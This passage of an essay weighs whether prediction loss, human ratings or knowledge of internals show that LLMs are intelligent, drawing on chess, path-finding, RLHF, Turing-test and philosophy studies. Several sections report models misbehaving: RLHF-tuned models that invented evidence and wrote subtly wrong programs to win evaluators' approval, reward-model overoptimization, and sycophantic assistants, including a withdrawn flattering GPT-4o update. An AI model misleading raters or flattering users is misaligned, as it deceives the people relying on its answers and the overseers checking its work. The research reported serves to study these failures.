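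The last two rows show what is possible, but developers don't normally try to spoil their own models. Even among ordinary networks, larger ones did 2 to 7 percentage points better on the tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and some networks kept improving on the tasks after their loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues argue that normal training favours networks whose loss barely changes when their parameters change slightly, and they found that such networks did better on the tasks.

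Two networks that always give the same probabilities are the same policy, so Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same score. The networks in this experiment differed in how easily a classifier could use what they had learned. This matters for LLMs because developers usually train a base model further, and two base models that predict equally well may not benefit equally from that training.

### Predicting chess moves and winning

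Researchers can separate prediction from goal achievement more cleanly in chess, because they can score the same system on how often it guesses a person's move and on how often it wins. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained networks called Maia on millions of online games between amateurs, one for each skill level. Maia guessed the human's move 46 to 52 per cent of the time, depending on the network and the players. Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead for the best move, chose the same move as the human only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. But Stockfish is stronger than any human and would easily beat Maia.

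So the better predictor was much worse at winning. Maia is scored on predicting amateurs' moves, including mistakes that a program built to win should avoid. If the players in the data always made the best move, predicting them perfectly would also mean playing perfectly.

A model trained on the games of weak players can play better than they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next move in chess games. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95 per cent against the weaker player.

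The model did this by choosing its most probable moves more often than its training data would suggest. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the probability p(a) of each move to

p_τ(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/τ)

Suppose 40 per cent of weak players find the best move in some position, and 10 per cent choose each of six bad moves. At a temperature of 1, a model that predicts these players perfectly plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5, it does so 73 per cent of the time, and near 0 it almost always does. In effect the players vote, and the best move wins because their mistakes differ. But if 60 per cent of them make the same mistake, a model at a low temperature repeats it almost every time. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because its data were less varied.

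The network and its loss are the same at every sampling temperature, but its strength at chess changes a lot with temperature, so the loss alone doesn't determine how well a model will achieve a goal.

### A path-finding task

The chess model predicted well and only had to use its predictions better. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found a task in which next-token training fails to produce a good predictor.

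The model has to find its way on a map where several separate paths lead away from one starting point. It receives the connections in random order, the start and the goal. For example, the start might be 7, the goal 8, and the connections

1→8, 7→3, 2→1, 4→6, 7→5, 9→4, 5→2, 3→9

The two paths from 7 are 7→3→9→4→6 and 7→5→2→1→8. Only the second reaches 8, so the correct answer is 7, 5, 2, 1, 8. It is easiest to find by working backwards from 8, since only 1 leads to 8, only 2 leads to 1, only 5 leads to 2, and 7 leads to 5.

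During next-token training, the model always receives the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict 1 after "7, 5, 2", it only needs to find the connection that begins with 2. This shortcut works for every step except the first, because two connections begin with 7. To choose between 3 and 5, the model has to find which path leads to the goal.

A model that learns only the shortcut gives the correct first step a probability of 0.5 and each of the other three steps a probability of nearly 1. Its average loss over the four steps is 0.693/4 ≈ 0.17 nats, and it will solve half the maps. With two paths of 20 points each, it would still solve only half the maps, even though it would predict about 97 per cent of the steps correctly when shown the correct path so far. This is another case of the deciding-token problem, and the experiment shows that models do get stuck on it.

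Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. Two were transformers, the design behind most LLMs, and the third used a different design called Mamba. One transformer was small, and the other, GPT-2 Large, had already learned from ordinary text. On most kinds of map, the networks learned the training examples perfectly but solved new maps about as often as if they had chosen a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, as a network using the shortcut would.

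The small transformer failed at the first step. When it received the correct first step, it almost always completed the path, even one with 40 points, so accumulating errors can't explain the failure.

The first step is the only one that the model can't predict with the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that further training doesn't teach the model to predict it, because the model gets no credit for partial progress. To find 5 in the example, it has to perform three backward look-ups correctly. If it had ten candidate operations for each look-up, only one combination in 1,000 would work, and a combination with two correct operations would do no better than a guess. The model could have learned the look-ups one at a time from the later steps of the answer, but the shortcut lets it predict those steps without learning the look-ups.

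Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, it still got only 50 per cent right on maps with two paths. So just giving the deciding token more weight in the loss wouldn't help.

### Repairing the training

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two fixes. In reversed training, the model writes the path from the goal back to the start, so each step has only one possible answer. In "teacherless" training, meaningless tokens replace the correct steps so far, so the model cannot use the shortcut and has to work out the whole path from the map. The table shows the percentage of new maps that GPT-2 Large then solved. The number of points includes the start.

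| Map | Random guess | Normal training | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths, 5 points each | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths, 20 points each | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths, 5 points each | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths, 5 points each | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths, 5 points each | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Reversed training also worked for the small transformer and Mamba, except on maps with 20 paths, so both designs can learn to find paths. Since Mamba shares the original failure, the transformer's design doesn't explain it. The failure comes from predicting one token at a time, with the correct earlier tokens supplied, when the answer starts with the hardest step.

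However, a better objective may not help if it is too hard for the network to learn. Teacherless training never worked for Mamba, and it worked for the small transformer only on the easiest maps. Without the correct steps to rely on, a network has to work out the whole path internally before writing its first token, and most of the networks could not learn to do this.

Something similar happens in addition. In 457 + 568 = 1025, the first digit of the answer depends on carries from the digits to its right. A small transformer learned to add three-digit numbers from fewer examples when it wrote the answer backwards. Teacherless training also helped, but less.

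Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects stories, because an author may plan a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it. A model could learn to explain the twist from those scenes without learning to plan them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text. They also did not test models larger than GPT-2 Large, from 2019. A model that has seen worked examples of path-finding might solve the maps easily.

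A perfect next-token predictor would solve every map, since the map determines the first step. Predicting well and reaching the goal therefore do not conflict here, whereas they do in chess with amateurs. The difficulty is learning to predict that first step. A model that writes its working before its answer could avoid this difficulty by tracing the path backwards, then copying it forwards. Next-token training can teach this if the training text contains such working.

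## Human ratings: what pleasing text measures

Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation, even if a better one exists. Preference tuning instead rewards answers that people say they prefer. Whether this makes a model better at achieving goals depends largely on how well raters can tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

### From comparisons to a reward

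After collecting raters' choices between pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number r(a). The usual method assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two of these numbers:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If both answers have the same reward, each wins half the time. An answer with a reward 1 higher than the other's wins 73 per cent of the time, and one with a reward 2 higher wins 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every reward would not change the predictions, so a high reward means only that raters would prefer this answer to most others, even if all the answers are bad.

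Finally, developers train the LLM to raise the reward while staying close to its earlier behaviour. They maximize

average r(y) − λ D(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer from the tuned model π, and π₀ is the model before tuning. D measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, as it did in the loss formula, and λ sets the price of moving. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

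Suppose a model gives a plain, correct answer 80 per cent of the time and a polished, wrong one 20 per cent of the time. The reward model mistakenly gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of 2. Tuning raises the share of wrong answers to 40 per cent with λ = 1 and to 65 per cent with λ = 0.5. A higher λ therefore limits both the damage from a bad reward and the benefit from a good one.

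### Two ways to raise approval

Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct. If raters accept a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Suppose 60 per cent of the answers are correct, and raters accept 90 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. They then approve 54 + 12 = 66 per cent of all answers. Now suppose the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so raters accept 60 per cent of them. Approval rises to 54 + 24 = 78 per cent, although the model is correct only as often as before. The share of answers that raters misjudge rises from 18 to 30 per cent.

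The model could also have reached 78 per cent approval by answering correctly 80 per cent of the time, with raters as strict as they were at the start. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell which happened.

By the same formula, each extra percentage point of correct answers raises approval by t − f points. This is 0.6 points with the original raters but 0.3 once they accept 60 per cent of wrong answers. Training therefore rewards correctness less as raters become easier to fool, and would not reward it at all if they accepted right and wrong answers equally often.

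### Copying a better model's style

We can first ask whether ratings track ability across models that nobody tuned on those ratings. In 2023, some developers tried to catch up with ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues did the same with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

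On standard tests of knowledge and coding, however, models trained on a wide range of ChatGPT conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The table gives scores on one of these tests, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied conversations | 10 | 15 |
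| Answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The models had learned mostly style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model used one too 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did 81 per cent of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list again in 83 per cent of second attempts. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. When asked about a machine learning method, one imitation model produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

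The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding requests from the human study because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, so the raters and the tests covered partly different abilities. The imitation models had also learned to stay on task, which is useful because the base models often failed to follow instructions. But raters who thought the imitations were as good as ChatGPT missed a large gap in factual knowledge. GPT-4 showed the same trends when it replaced the human judges, so using an AI system as a rater doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

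### When tuning makes raters worse

The imitation models never trained on ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on the effects of that training. It compared models on two tasks with known correct answers, before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference tuning with a reward model).

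In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, the model had to write a program that passed about 34 tests. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they studied how people checked programs. People usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

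The human evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten and could run the programs. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the original or the tuned model.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' errors before, % | Evaluators' errors after, % |
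|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. As in the approval example, raters accepted more answers because they made more mistakes. In the reading task with the first reward model, raters accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before tuning and 65 per cent afterwards. Their overall error rate was 58.5 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

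The tuned models argued for wrong answers by picking out or inventing favourable evidence, and by making consistent arguments with subtle flaws. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, and partly wrong programs still passed the evaluators' own tests. Nobody had asked the models to mislead, and Wen and colleagues emphasize that earlier studies had often produced such behaviour deliberately, for instance by instructing the model to deceive.

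In Legg and Hutter's terms, these models had become better at achieving a goal, since a hurried reader can be treated as an environment and the reader's approval as the reward. But they hadn't become better at answering questions, which the rating was supposed to measure.

The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had a tight time limit. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so most evaluators can't have read the whole passage and had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With more time, they would probably have made fewer mistakes. But people often ask an LLM about a document to avoid reading it, so the hurried evaluators may be fairly typical of users.

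### Optimizing a reward model too far

The approval example assumes that tuning raises the approval of actual people. But the LLM is trained on a reward model's predictions of what they would approve, and these can also be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this problem. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, then either selected answers that scored highly on the smaller models or trained an LLM to produce such answers.

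The gold reward first rose and then fell. The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. For this method, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of D(π ‖ π₀), and α and β depend on the reward model. The distance grows slowly with the number of answers, because D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gold reward of 0.83, and the best of 150 gives 1.00. Choosing from more answers then lowers the gold reward, to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000, even though the last has the highest predicted reward. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd.

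Random errors alone wouldn't produce this fall in the gold reward. Suppose the predicted reward is the gold reward plus random noise, and the gold reward and the noise have equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, since noise accounts for half of its lead. The gold reward rises more slowly than the predicted reward, but it never falls. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as a reward model that makes larger mistakes on answers unlike the ones it was trained on.

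More comparisons and larger reward models raised gold rewards, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The penalty for moving away from the original model didn't improve the trade-off in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping the training early. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since derived a formula that includes the amount of preference data. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold verdicts.

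The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same form fits models that learn directly from comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. These models tended to exploit length, but penalizing long answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

All three studies use a model in place of human raters, so they concern the gap between the approval that model predicts and the approval people actually give. A developer could close that gap with more data and still get a language model that people approve of for bad reasons.

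### Flattery

People also tend to like being agreed with. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants consistently flattered users, for example by changing their answers to fit a user's opinion. In the data used for preference tuning, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to a correct one.

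Newer models still do this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants in the paper's experiments rated the flattering answers as higher in quality. Tuning a model on such ratings would therefore reward flattery.

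OpenAI did something like this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said that a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

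The episode suggests that ratings don't all measure the same thing. Users' immediate reactions favoured the update, while the testers' considered opinions and the public reaction a few days later did not. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer while reading it, but bad advice may cause harm months later.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, publishes a widely used ranking of models based on visitors' votes. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then uses the preference formula to score whole models instead of single answers. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

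The votes carry some information about quality. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) asked experts to check a sample of answers with a search engine, spending several minutes on each comparison. Visitors agreed with the experts 72 to 83 per cent of the time, not far below the 79 to 90 per cent at which experts agreed with each other. The Arena's ranking also resembles the results of objective tests. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used questions with known answers, chosen to resemble what people ask online, and its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.96 with the Arena's.

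This is good evidence that votes track ability across models that differ a lot. The evidence is weaker once developers optimize for votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

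Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30 per cent. A company can train its models on this data to suit what visitors ask and like. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Llama 4 also provides a comparison close to an experiment. In April 2025, a version of its Maverick model that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place in the Arena. The version that Meta released to the public ranked far lower when the Arena added it. Both came from the same family, so the gap probably reflects tuning for votes more than a difference in ability. The Arena has since adjusted its rankings for style, such as length and formatting, which removes some of the advantage, but it can't adjust for every way to please a voter.

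### The Turing test as a rating

Judges in the game Turing proposed in 1950 also rate text, but for how human it seems. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had 284 people play 1,023 games. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The table shows how often judges chose the machine. The persona was a set of instructions for the machine to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

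| Machine | All games, % | Students, % | Online workers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| Eliza | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | 17 | 25 |

A longer, 15-minute version of the game with the same persona gave similar results. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so this version used GPT-5, which judges chose 59 per cent of the time. They chose Eliza 17 per cent of the time.

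The baselines make it hard to read these numbers as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o did about as well as Eliza, a 1960s program that rearranges the user's words, even though GPT-4o can write programs and answer questions in many languages. Some judges picked Eliza because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI system. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, an earlier online test by the same authors, also found that Eliza, at 22 per cent, did about as well as GPT-3.5, at 20 per cent.

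The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, so they mostly weren't looking for intelligence. The most common reasons for their verdicts concerned linguistic style. One of the most reliable signs of a human was ignorance of a fact that any AI system should be able to supply. Success in this test requires imitating people's weaknesses, as it does for Maia, the chess program that predicts amateurs' moves. A model must therefore avoid displaying knowledge that people lack.

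The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing the network. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't invalidate the result, since every program needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into the model. This is a fair reply to the objection that the model didn't really pass, but who worked out the strategy still matters for the question of goals. Even without the persona, the instructions told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge. The researchers then supplied the strategy, after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

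Jones and Bergen also argue that a model can't succeed by simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the person it competes with. This is only partly convincing, because if judges decide mostly by style, the model with the most convincing style wins, whatever else it can do. Sustaining a persona through 15 minutes of unplanned questions is still a real ability, which Eliza lacks. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more precisely how well someone's behaviour fits the judge's idea of a human. Johnson mentions the 73 per cent figure alongside Chen and colleagues' claim that LLMs already have general intelligence, but Chen and colleagues treat conversation as only the lowest level of evidence.

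### Plausibility in place of verification

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think these failures have a common cause. With a search engine, the reader has to compare documents and decide which to trust, but an LLM returns one finished answer, so the reader can skip the comparison. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which people accept a text because it is plausible instead of checking it, and feel they know something without having judged the evidence.

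This fits the experiments well as a claim about readers. Crowd workers in the study by Gudibande and colleagues accepted confident, well-organized answers with false content, and hurried evaluators in the reading task trusted the model's argument.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that language models don't aim at truth at all, because a model writes by a random walk from token to token in which true and false continuations differ only in probability. In their view, larger models become more fluent, and tools such as document search make a model "more convincing rather than more knowing".

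The random walk doesn't support this conclusion by itself. Any policy that samples tokens from probabilities fits the description, including an imaginary one that always gives the correct answer a probability of 1. The conclusion depends on how the model got its probabilities. Preference tuning does reward plausibility, as they say, but outcome training rewards a model for writing programs that pass their tests, and a program that merely looks right will fail a thorough set. They do accept that external mechanisms can keep a model's output tied to the facts, and running a program is one such mechanism.

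### When ratings are informative

In the approval formula, ratings reflect correctness when raters accept most correct answers and few wrong ones. Anything that helps raters do this makes the ratings more useful. If raters accept 95 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, a model that answers correctly 60 per cent of the time gets 59 per cent approval. Doubling the acceptance rate of its wrong answers would raise its approval by only 2 points, while answering correctly 80 per cent of the time would raise it by 18.

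The right kind of expertise can help raters. Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert raters and difficult questions, because crowd workers miss errors outside their knowledge. Knowing a lot about LLMs helped people spot them in the earlier online Turing test, but not in the 2026 one. The students in the 2026 test did better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about things everyone on their campus would know.

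Being able to check an answer seems to help too. Before the model was tuned, the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, who could run the code, made mistakes 31 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for the readers. This is only weak evidence, because the programmers also had more time and the tasks differed in other ways.

Ratings work best for comparing models that differ a lot. In the imitation study, larger base models got better ratings and also did better on the standard tests. Ratings and test scores diverged only when more imitation data was added. Moderate tuning can also produce real gains, since Gao and colleagues' gold reward rose before it fell. For some requests, such as a condolence letter or a joke, people's reactions are a large part of what makes an answer good, so ratings measure much of its quality directly.

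Even the experiments that show raters failing depend on human judgement. Groups of three to five people decided the correct answers in the reading task, and people also wrote the tests for the programs, in both cases without a time limit. Their judgements are good enough to serve as the standard, but they cost too much to use on every answer a model writes in training. An automatic check is cheaper, but it solves the problem only if it is thorough. The programming model trained on two easy tests and no human ratings, and it still learned to write wrong programs that people accepted.

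## Opaque internals: what the objection shows

Prediction scores and human ratings are both based on a language model's output. Critics object that nobody can see how the model produces that output, and they draw two conclusions from this. Some say that LLMs may not be intelligent, because the wrong kind of internal process disqualifies a system whatever it does. Others say only that we can't learn what intelligence is from LLMs, because an example that nobody can explain isn't a theory. One can accept one conclusion and reject the other. For example, someone who doesn't know how a crow's brain works can still be sure that the crow is clever, but can't learn what cleverness is just by pointing at the crow.

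### Block's machine

The best-known argument that a system with the wrong internals cannot be intelligent comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block first strengthens the opposing view as much as he can. Its weakness is its reliance on human judges, whom programs as simple as Eliza can fool, so he removes the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A clever person who pretends to be stupid still has this capacity, and so does someone who is paralysed.

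Block then describes a machine that has the capacity but no intelligence. English has a finite number of words, and a typist can only type so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In Block's example, a huge team of programmers writes down all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It then does the same with the interrogator's next remark. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

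He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. His games look brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block accepts that a system can be intelligent without working like a human brain. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to call Martians who wrote good books and made good films unintelligent because their brains used different principles. His argument requires only that at least one kind of process rules out intelligence. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may be related to general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more.

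The example also causes trouble for the goal-based definition, because Legg and Hutter's formula would give the same score to a person and to a table with the same policy. Supporters of the formula can accept this, since the table would be just as useful as the person, or they can add a condition about how the system works. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, instead argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. To succeed, such a reply has to find a flaw in the behaviour that a bigger table couldn't fix, which looks difficult because Block lets the programmers make the table as large as they like.

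In 2026, Maudlin used the look-up table against Chen and colleagues' claim that LLMs already have general intelligence. A common response is that the table would be larger than the visible universe. In his comments at Daily Nous, Maudlin agrees but thinks this is beside the point. He says that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, we can still ask how large it has to be, and that LLMs prove it can be much smaller than the universe.

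That last step assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about. To show that an LLM is a smaller system of the same unintelligent kind, Maudlin would need evidence about what LLMs do internally.

### Why an LLM is not a look-up table

Suppose an LLM has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and we want a table with one row for every possible prompt of exactly 20 tokens, which is about the length of this sentence's first half. The table needs

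100,000^20 = 10^100 rows

The visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, and even the largest LLMs probably have no more than about 10^13 parameters. Most of the rows would be gibberish, but even without those, if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 10^20 possible 20-token prompts, or ten million for every parameter. Users also write much longer prompts.

An LLM can't store all the text it learned from. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro estimates that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and its training text 4,000 to 15,000, which makes the model about 30 to 100 times smaller than the text. He cautions that models do memorize some passages and test questions, and that an ordinary file-compression program also makes text smaller without understanding it.

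So an LLM must do something other than look up stored replies, but it could still be a patchwork of shortcuts. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to find paths on maps, and the networks learned to follow a path without learning to choose the right one. Such a shortcut takes up very little space, and a large model has room for a great many. The size of the table of stored replies therefore doesn't help distinguish a model with thousands of narrow tricks from one that has learned general principles.

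### Human brains are opaque too

Neuroscientists can't explain how a brain writes a poem or proves a theorem, so if opacity disqualified LLMs from counting as intelligent, it would disqualify people too. Chen and colleagues judge both by their behaviour.

Maudlin replies that we have other evidence about people. Each of us knows from our own case what a human brain can do, and other people have brains much like ours. He compares this with shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing fake apples.

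Bayes' rule makes the comparison more exact:

odds after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour if intelligent) / P(behaviour if not)

Suppose that before any conversation we think a human has a 99 per cent chance of being intelligent and an LLM has a 10 per cent chance. If good conversation is 20 times as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one, it raises the human's chance to 99.9 per cent and the LLM's to 69 per cent. But LLMs learned from a vast amount of human conversation, so perhaps an unintelligent LLM would often converse well too. If good conversation is only twice as likely from an intelligent LLM as from an unintelligent one, the LLM's chance rises to 18 per cent.

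Maudlin is therefore right that the same behaviour can support different conclusions about a person and a machine. But on his own account biology is evidence, and other evidence can make up for its absence. He says the inference from behaviour to intelligence would be more plausible for a silicon-based alien, which presumably would have evolved. If an LLM starts with a 10 per cent chance of being intelligent, seven independent results, each twice as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one, would raise that chance to 93 per cent. However, results are rarely independent, because one shortcut may be enough to pass several tests. Evidence about the model's internals would be especially useful because it can show whether the model uses a shortcut.

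### The objective does not determine the algorithm

LLMs are trained to predict the next token, but there is often more than one way to do that. Knowing the training objective is therefore not enough to know what happens inside the model. Some critics overlook this when they argue that an LLM can't really be reasoning because it is just a next-token predictor.

A small network studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023 used two. It learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. According to Gilestro, the network first memorized its training examples, then switched to an algorithm. The algorithm represents numbers as angles and combines them with identities such as

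cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Unlike a memorized table, the algorithm works for new sums. The objective stayed the same throughout, so someone who knew only the objective could not have known which method the network was using.

Scott Alexander makes the same point about people in his essay at Astral Codex Ten. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, but someone adding two numbers is not thinking about reproduction. His LLM example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks. To predict whether a line will end, the model has to track how many characters the line contains so far and compare this with the usual length. Claude represents the position as a point on a curve in six dimensions and compares positions by rotating the curve, instead of using the simpler method of a separate internal signal for each of perhaps 100 positions. The task is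 literally next-token prediction, but the model does it by calculating.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that calling LLMs just next token predictors also misdescribes what they are for. An LLM multiplies numbers, but people don't usually call it "just a number cruncher", because developers trained it to predict tokens. Developers later train it to answer questions, so by the same reasoning it is a question answerer too. They compare LLMs to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started selling it as one and improving it for that use. They also point out that calling two models token predictors doesn't explain why one is good at baseball history and the other at baking advice.

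These are good reasons to drop the word "just". But a thing's function doesn't determine how well it works. The training objective also doesn't determine which algorithm a model learns, so training may find a poor one. The same objective that led Claude to count characters led the path-finding networks to a shortcut.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro thinks many people who deny that LLMs are intelligent would keep denying it whatever the evidence. He calls this the mimicry trap. Someone who is already sure that a certain kind of being can't have some ability sees behaviour that would normally count as evidence of it, and explains the behaviour away as imitation.

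Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry as a teenager. In 1772 a committee of 18 prominent men questioned her about whether she could have written it, and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument, not the wrongs done to enslaved people. He gives similar examples from research on crows and bees, and mentions that his own laboratory studies insect cognition.

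Gilestro challenges sceptics to say what an LLM would have to do to change their minds. The answer must describe a test that someone could run, it must count equally for humans and animals, and the sceptic must state it before seeing the result. He argues that the philosopher Luciano Floridi fails the challenge. Floridi says that intelligence requires processing meanings, and that LLMs process only the form of text. If Floridi gives no way to check the second claim, no result could count against his conclusion.

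The challenge is useful, but in all of Gilestro's historical examples the sceptics were wrong. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was responding to tiny movements the questioner made without noticing. The way Hans produced his answers made the sceptics right that he was not doing arithmetic. Pfungst would have met Gilestro's challenge, since he had a test that Hans could have passed.

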